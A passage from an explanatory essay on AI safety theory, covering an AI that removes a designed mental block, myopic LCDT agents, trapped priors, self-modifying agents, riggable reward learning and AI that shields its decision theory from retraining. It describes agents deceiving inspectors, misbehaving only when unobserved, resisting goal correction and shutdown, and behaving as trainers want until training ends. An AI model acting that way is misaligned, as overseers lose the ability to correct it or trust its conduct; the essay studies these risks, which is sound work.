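3. The likely explanation is that its makers put the block there to protect it. But the block is also what it would expect to find if a distant superintelligence had already taken control of it and was posing as its makers.
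4. By its own values, it has to rule this out, so it removes the block.
5. It must then design its own defences against distant minds, without any help from its makers.

The essay concludes that the makers would do better to give the AI sound defences from the start, which it calls a "logical immune system". The AI would have no reason to remove defences that helped it do what it wanted.

The argument is strong against an exclusion that walls off one subject. It shows that good intentions in the AI can make the wall less secure, because an AI that didn't care who its makers were would have no reason to investigate. But the argument rests on a single story, as the essay admits, and the comparison in the essay's title is lopsided. The essay gives reasons why exclusion is difficult. Good defences might be even harder to build, but the essay says nothing about them except that its author has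 no idea how to build them.

Yudkowsky had already suggested a different reply, that partial ignorance would satisfy most practical reasons for excluding a subject. The AI would not need to predict everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded subject. On this view, an AI might be safe enough if it knew that distant superintelligences might exist but never worked out what any of them wanted. It would also find the block less mysterious, since its makers could tell it what the block was for. It might not believe them, however, which is the problem in step 3.

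Designers could also list the few subjects that the AI may model and exclude everything else. If an AI designed bridges in a simulated workshop with no people in it, so many subjects would be missing that no single one would stand out as suspicious. A very capable AI would still do better if it learned about the computer running the workshop, so this restriction makes learning about the outside less attractive but doesn't prevent it.

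### Limiting what a decision may use

The difficulties so far come from trying to control what a mind knows. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes restricting how an AI makes decisions, rather than what it knows, to stop it from deceiving people. An agent deceives someone because it expects the deception to change what that person does, so the proposal has the agent choose as if its acts could not affect anyone else's decisions.

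A lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) agent has an accurate model of the world, including how people respond to it. When it has to choose, it copies this model and, in the copy, cuts the last link in every causal path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It assumes instead that those decisions respond to a fixed guess about what it will do.

Suppose an AI receives a payoff of 10 if an inspector approves a faulty machine. The inspector approves 90 per cent of the machines that the AI reports as working and 10 per cent of those it reports as faulty. A false report takes effort, which reduces the AI's payoff by 0.1.

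| Agent | Value of a false report | Value of a true report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal agent | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| LCDT agent whose fixed guess is even | 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The LCDT agent tells the truth, although it knows that lying works. It doesn't value honesty, and if lying took no effort, it would be indifferent between a true report and a false one.

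The proposal also considers an agent with bad aims that cannot tell whether it is in a test. If it misbehaves in the test, it gains 1 and its overseers stop it. If it behaves well, it moves on to real use, where misbehaving gains it 4 and behaving well gains it nothing. With one test and one real occasion, an agent that fixed its policy in advance would do best to misbehave with probability 5/8, so it would often pass the test. (The proposal gives the figure as one third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent ignores what good behaviour now would let it do later, so it always misbehaves at the first opportunity. Its designers want this because they can catch it in the test.

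An LCDT agent also has no reason to rewrite itself to escape the restriction, at least in the problems the proposal examines. Rewriting itself would help only by changing its later decisions, and it assumes it cannot affect those. The AI that removed its mental block had no such restriction on its choices.

The best-known weakness is that the agent also sees no reason to influence people honestly. It would not ask a person to open a door, because it assumes the person will do the same thing whether or not it asks. If a person rewards it for good work, it sees no connection between the work and the reward, so a random act looks as good as any other. The proposal therefore recommends LCDT mainly for systems that imitate or simulate, which have little need to influence anyone.

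The restriction also doesn't prevent some undesirable plans. An LCDT agent can still pursue long-term aims through machinery, as long as the plan doesn't work by influencing another agent's decision. It might even start a factory expecting its later self to continue the work, if its fixed guess about its own behaviour is that it probably will. One commenter on the proposal called LCDT a useful but imperfect safety tool and pointed out that much depends on how designers choose the fixed guess.

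Finally, the agent must recognize which things in its model are agents, because it cuts only the links that lead to their decisions. If it represents the inspector as a collection of cells and electrical signals, none of which is an agent by itself, it will find no link to cut. It can then work out which report will produce the signals that lead to approval, and will lie like an ordinary causal agent.

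## Locked-in error, protected goals and who sets the limits

A person who keeps evidence from herself, or a designer who keeps a subject from an AI, may have a good reason that later disappears. In one of Neth's examples, Ann should look away from a coin toss if her chance of over-reacting to it is above 1/7. Suppose she then studies statistics and the chance falls to 1/20. Watching would now be worth about $0.22 to her per toss. But she still looks away every time, so she doesn't see that her reactions have improved.

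### Trapped priors

A mind can get stuck in a similar way without deciding to avoid anything. *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality* (Alexander, 2021) describes beliefs held so firmly that people experience even contrary evidence as support. Its main example is a phobia of dogs. If a therapist locks a frightened patient in a room with a calm Rottweiler, the patient may come out more afraid, because she has learned from her own terror rather than from the dog's behaviour.

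Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her neighbour's dog is dangerous, which is odds of 9 to 1. On each visit the dog either stays calm or growls. A dangerous dog would stay calm on 40 per cent of visits and a safe dog on 80 per cent, so a calm visit should halve the odds of danger and a growl should triple them. The dog is in fact safe and growls on every fifth visit. The table shows the probability of danger she would reach in three different ways.

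| Visits so far | She counts every visit correctly | She lets a calm visit cut the odds by only 10 per cent | She experiences every calm visit as a growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.97 | over 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |

A person who discounts contrary evidence can still correct a false belief. If the dog never growled, a woman who discounted the calm visits would still come to think it was probably safe, though after 21 visits instead of the 4 needed without discounting. She stays wrong because the dog occasionally growls. She counts each growl in full, so four calm visits don't make up for one unless each visit cuts the odds that the dog is dangerous by at least 24 per cent.

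Someone who updates correctly can't get trapped in this way unless she starts out completely certain, because a calm visit lowers her probability of danger from any other starting point. Alexander's patient counts her prior twice, because her fear affects how she perceives the dog and she then treats that perception as new evidence for the fear.

Suppose she remembers a visit as threatening whenever danger still seems more likely than not at the end of it. If her odds of danger start at 9 to 1, a calm visit should halve them to 4.5 to 1. Danger still seems likely, so she remembers a threat and instead triples her original odds to 27 to 1. If she had started below 2 to 1, the same visit would have brought the odds below even, and she would have remembered the dog as calm.

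Alexander suggests that political and religious biases work like this too, but he doesn't estimate how often it happens. Wood and Porter's experiments with factual corrections suggest it is uncommon in politics.

Subtler processes can also harden a belief or slow its correction. In the model in *Interpretive Blindness* (2021), people interpret testimony in light of what they already believe, then count that interpretation as evidence for the belief. Their confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.99 within four stages of evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes someone who is unsure whether to trust a source. A report that contradicts her belief also makes the source look less reliable, so she revises the belief less than she would if she trusted the source fully. That inference can be correct, but it makes it harder for a source to correct the people who disagree with it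 most.

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that two Bayesians with strong opposing views can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, and that this divergence is therefore not irrational. However, the paper measures the distance between them as an angle in an abstract space, and other measures might give a different result. Even if correct reasoners can diverge, people who diverge may still be reasoning badly.

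A filter adopted just to save effort can also lock in a mistake. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) examines people who ignore weak evidence because they can't process everything. Suppose a nurse wonders whether a full moon raises the chance of a chaotic shift from 5 to 10 per cent. Each chaotic full-moon shift doubles the odds that it does, while each quiet one lowers them by only about 5 per cent, so she ignores the quiet ones.

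If the moon has no effect, she can expect one chaotic shift in every 20. Counting all 20 shifts would lower the odds that it does have an effect by 28 per cent, but with her filter those odds double. A nurse who knew exactly what her filter removed could correct for it, but the model assumes that people can't do this for each question separately and must form beliefs in the same way across many questions.

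### Reopening a closed question

An expiry date is the simplest protection against keeping a block after the reason for it has gone. Ann could resolve to look away for a year and then start watching again. If she still over-reacts a quarter of the time after the year is up, each toss she watches will cost her $0.25 on average, so she gives up some protection to learn whether she needs it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never finishes observing the consequences. An agent can at least compare a temporary change with what came before and after it.

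A rule should also expire at a time when the agent isn't tempted to break it. If the man who refuses to test his tolerance for cheese lets his rule lapse at the dinner table, he will decide whether to renew it with the cheese in front of him.

With partial access, Ann can test herself without risking money, by watching the tosses and writing down the bets she would have made. If she gets through 30 tosses without over-reacting, her error rate is probably below 1/7, because at that rate she would have only about a 1 per cent chance of such a run. The test is less realistic than real betting, though, since she may stay calm only because no money is at stake.

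Therapists who treat phobias also use partial access. Alexander describes patients who look at pictures of dogs, then sit in a room with a caged puppy, and only much later meet a Rottweiler. This works for the woman in the earlier example because she can learn from a calm visit if her odds of danger start below 2 to 1, as they might for a puppy. But the process is slow, and calm puppies are weak evidence about Rottweilers.

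A reviewer who sees the hidden evidence can lift a block without first exposing the protected part to that evidence. The agent then depends on the reviewer's competence and motives. The reviewer may have to distinguish corruption from discovery, as when money is held in escrow to guard against a change in values. The reviewer's decisions can also reveal the hidden evidence, as the doctor's silence about the cheese test would have done.

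### The corrupted gatekeeper

Some part of the agent has to decide what the other parts may not know, and that part may be the corrupted one. In the city that hides bidders' names from its assessors, suppose the purchasing chief, whose brother-in-law is bidding, proposes hiding the bidders' past work too, because an assessor might recognise a firm from its roads. The brother-in-law's roads have crumbled, and the assessors would reject him if they knew, but the proposal sounds like ordinary good practice.

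The city could appoint someone to check the chief, but that person might also be corrupt, and so might anyone who checks the checker. Adding a checker can still help. If the chief and the checker each have a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of each other, and a bad proposal needs approval from both, it gets through at most 1 per cent of the time. If the chief appoints the checker, and when corrupt picks a friend who will approve bad proposals, the limit is still 10 per cent.

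One way to stop the regress is to bind everybody in advance, when judgment is least distorted. The city council could decide which facts to hide before it invites bids. A council that doesn't know who will bid has less reason to favour anyone, although the chief may already know that his brother-in-law always bids. But at that stage the council also knows less about what the assessors will need. Commitment races are an extreme case of this difficulty, because an agent in one has a reason to bind itself before it has thought at all.

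The city could instead give the key to an outsider, such as an auditor from another city who receives the bids and decides what the assessors see. Medical trials use this method successfully. An auditor can respond to events that the council didn't foresee, and has no relatives among the bidders. But somebody has to choose the auditor, and a chief who can't change the list himself may try to influence the person who can.

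Finally, the city could agree to hide a fact from assessors only when a public record shows that they choose worse roads if they know it. The chief would then need evidence for his proposal, and rival firms could check it. But the record would take years to build, someone would have to decide what goes into it, and some assessors would have to see the disputed facts to provide a comparison.

None of these answers proves that the gatekeeper is sound, but they fail for different reasons, so a corrupt chief will find it much harder to get past all three than past one. The public record is probably the hardest for a single person to distort. An agent that is alone and facing something new has neither a record nor an outsider, so it has to rely on what it decided beforehand.

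### Agents that can rewrite their goals

An agent's goals can also change or get stuck. A founder who writes a charity's purpose into its charter is protecting that purpose from trustees who might want to change it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent that can rewrite its own utility function will choose to keep it unchanged. In their model, each action affects the world and selects the utility function or policy the agent will use at the next step.

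Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility depends on winning, but it discovers a bug that would let it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it wins half its games when it tries and 5 per cent when it doesn't, and each game counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Using the bug would affect its play from the next game on.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of leaving the goal alone | Value of setting utility to 1 |
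|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent to it, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because a later self with nothing to gain from winning would stop trying. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster.

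Under the theorem, the agent keeps its goal whether or not the goal is good. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If learning gradually changes the function, the agent will want to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this leaves its utility function unchanged.

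The proof also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may choose an act worth up to ε less than the best one. If γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, such an agent may by step t have lost as much as

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to everything it could have gained. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. This can happen because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 1 that lies 50 steps away counts for only 0.005 today, which is small enough for the agent to overlook.

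An agent that always chooses the best act by its own standards, but is slightly wrong about the correct utility function, does much better. In the same example, it loses at most about 0.2, however long it runs. Mistaken beliefs about the world don't lead to growing losses either. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Still, their result suggests that a fault in the part that chooses acts is more dangerous than an equally small fault in the parts that store beliefs and goals.

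Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it. They may be right about what rationality requires, but their argument doesn't affect the realistic chess player. That agent decides whether to change its goal while it still wants to win, and judged by that goal, the change lowers its expected utility from 5 to 0.95.

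### Agents that steer their own teachers

Designers who don't know how to write down the right goal may want an AI to learn it from people. If the AI acts on what it has learned so far while it is still learning, it may have a reason to influence what people teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names.

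They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent discovers. If h is everything the agent has done and observed, R a possible goal and μ a possible world, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

This would be true of the child if both parents were certain to give the same answer. Asking either would only reveal which answer it was.

A process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the goal it should expect to end up with on average. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. In an intermediate case, the parents' answers are independent coin tosses. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but its choice may still determine which goal it gets.

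Armstrong and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on a small grid. An agent with the banker's goal gets a reward of 10 for reaching money, and one with the doctor's goal gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each goal equal weight. The father stands closer than the mother, but the correct goal is the one the mother would name.

| What the parents would say | What the agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the correct goal | Best possible |
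|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent practises deliberate ignorance. It knows what they would say, but its goal doesn't change until it asks. Asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1, so it doesn't ask. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the answer would change the utilities used to make the next choice. In the first row, the agent makes the opposite mistake. It walks over to ask a question whose answer it already knows, because it can't fully adopt the banker's goal until it hears the answer.

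As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something outside the agent's control. They imagine telling an AI to pursue the goal that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the envelope were to be filled an hour from now instead, the AI could write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told to pursue the goal that people would have written had they never switched it on.

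This is a form of precommitment and has the same drawback. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who make it uninfluenceable must therefore decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. They can't easily prevent the AI from steering its goal and also stay free to correct that goal later.

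### An agent that doesn't know its own goal

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes keeping an agent ignorant of its utility function. This "oblivious agent" can submit a possible outcome to a component it can't inspect and get back a score. Once it has chosen an act, it forgets the score, but it can't delete anything else from its memory. Its full utility is the score minus a penalty for what it knows about how the scoring works.

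Garcia expects this to make the agent do what its designers want. When it misbehaves, people will correct it, and it will learn about the hidden function from their corrections. To avoid the penalty, it tries to work out what its designers would approve of and does that. Suppose an act the designers would hate scores 10, an acceptable one scores 4, and a correction brings a penalty of 8. If correction is certain, the bad act is worth only 2, so the agent chooses the acceptable one.

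If the agent can hide the bad act with probability p, the act is worth 10 − 8(1 − p), which is more than 4 when p is above 0.25. Garcia replies that for any p below 1, some penalty is large enough to deter the agent. That is true, but the designers have to set the penalty before they know how good the agent will become at deception. At p = 0.99 the penalty would have to exceed 600, and no finite penalty works for every p below 1.

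The agent is also unlikely to stay ignorant. It remembers its past situations and actions, and each choice reveals which available option scored best. Garcia acknowledges that the agent could infer the hidden function from its own actions, but expects it to avoid this reasoning because the penalty would be permanent. To do so, the agent would have to recognise which thoughts lead to the answer, like the mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime. Some component also has to measure how much the agent knows about the hidden function, and that component needs access to the function itself.

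The agent is also supposed to model its designers' intentions accurately, which can conflict with keeping the function hidden. Designers normally try to make the function match their intentions, and the better they succeed, the more the agent learns about it by understanding them. Garcia says the agent might try to change what people want, and leaves this problem for later work. Nobody has tested the design, and Garcia is unsure whether it could apply to language models.

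### Approving of one's later self

An agent that trusted its later self would have less need for such restrictions. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later self if, given some range of possible modifications to that self, it would not prefer to make any of them. They examine when updateless agents meet this condition.

Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. Under that assumption, an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because for any policy that involves rewriting, another produces the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much. But this is a weak test of trust, because the later self has nothing left to decide.

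Agents that choose one act at a time are more realistic and can fail the test. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember on the second what it did on the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other press is red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − q) from pressing green, so it picks red if q is above 2/3. An agent that presses red both times for this reason would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

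Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to rewrite itself if problems of this kind don't arise and some further conditions hold. The agent must know what rule it will use to choose its later acts and how good its later choice will be, but it doesn't have to predict the acts themselves. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Each modification can change only one response. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and don't claim that any practical agent meets the conditions.

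A footnote contains the most important assumption for an agent that doubts its own parts, which is that the details of the hardware don't matter as long as it runs the program faithfully. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because the song may override his resolution to sail home. If he were certain to keep that resolution, the ropes would be useless. Similarly, an agent on hostile hardware can approve of every decision its program would make and still want to be restrained, because the hardware may not carry out those decisions.

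Some decision theories can give an agent reason to switch to a different one. Suppose an agent that uses causal decision theory expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor who will examine it tonight. It would like to become an agent that takes only the opaque box, because it would then expect about $1,000,000 instead of about $1,000. But if the predictor examined it yesterday, the agent thinks the change would only lose it $1,000, so it prefers to stay as it is.

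An AI might therefore protect its decision theory from retraining for the same reason that a realistic agent protects its goal. It would need to have an aim that extends beyond its training and to expect training to give it a decision theory that it now thinks would serve that aim less well. It could then behave as its trainers wanted until training ended. This could happen even if the trainers had given it the right goals. They would have trouble changing its mind by argument, because it would judge their arguments using the decision theory they wanted to replace.

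Protecting a decision theory takes more elaborate reasoning than protecting a goal, so it would probably appear later in training, in an AI better able to hide it. It is unclear how likely this is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an argument by Gallow that agents with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving them, but wouldn't be certain to do so. Experimenters have observed some language models resisting training that would change their behaviour, though this doesn't show that any of them was protecting a decision theory. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the experimental case that AI systems would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree needs substantially more evidence.
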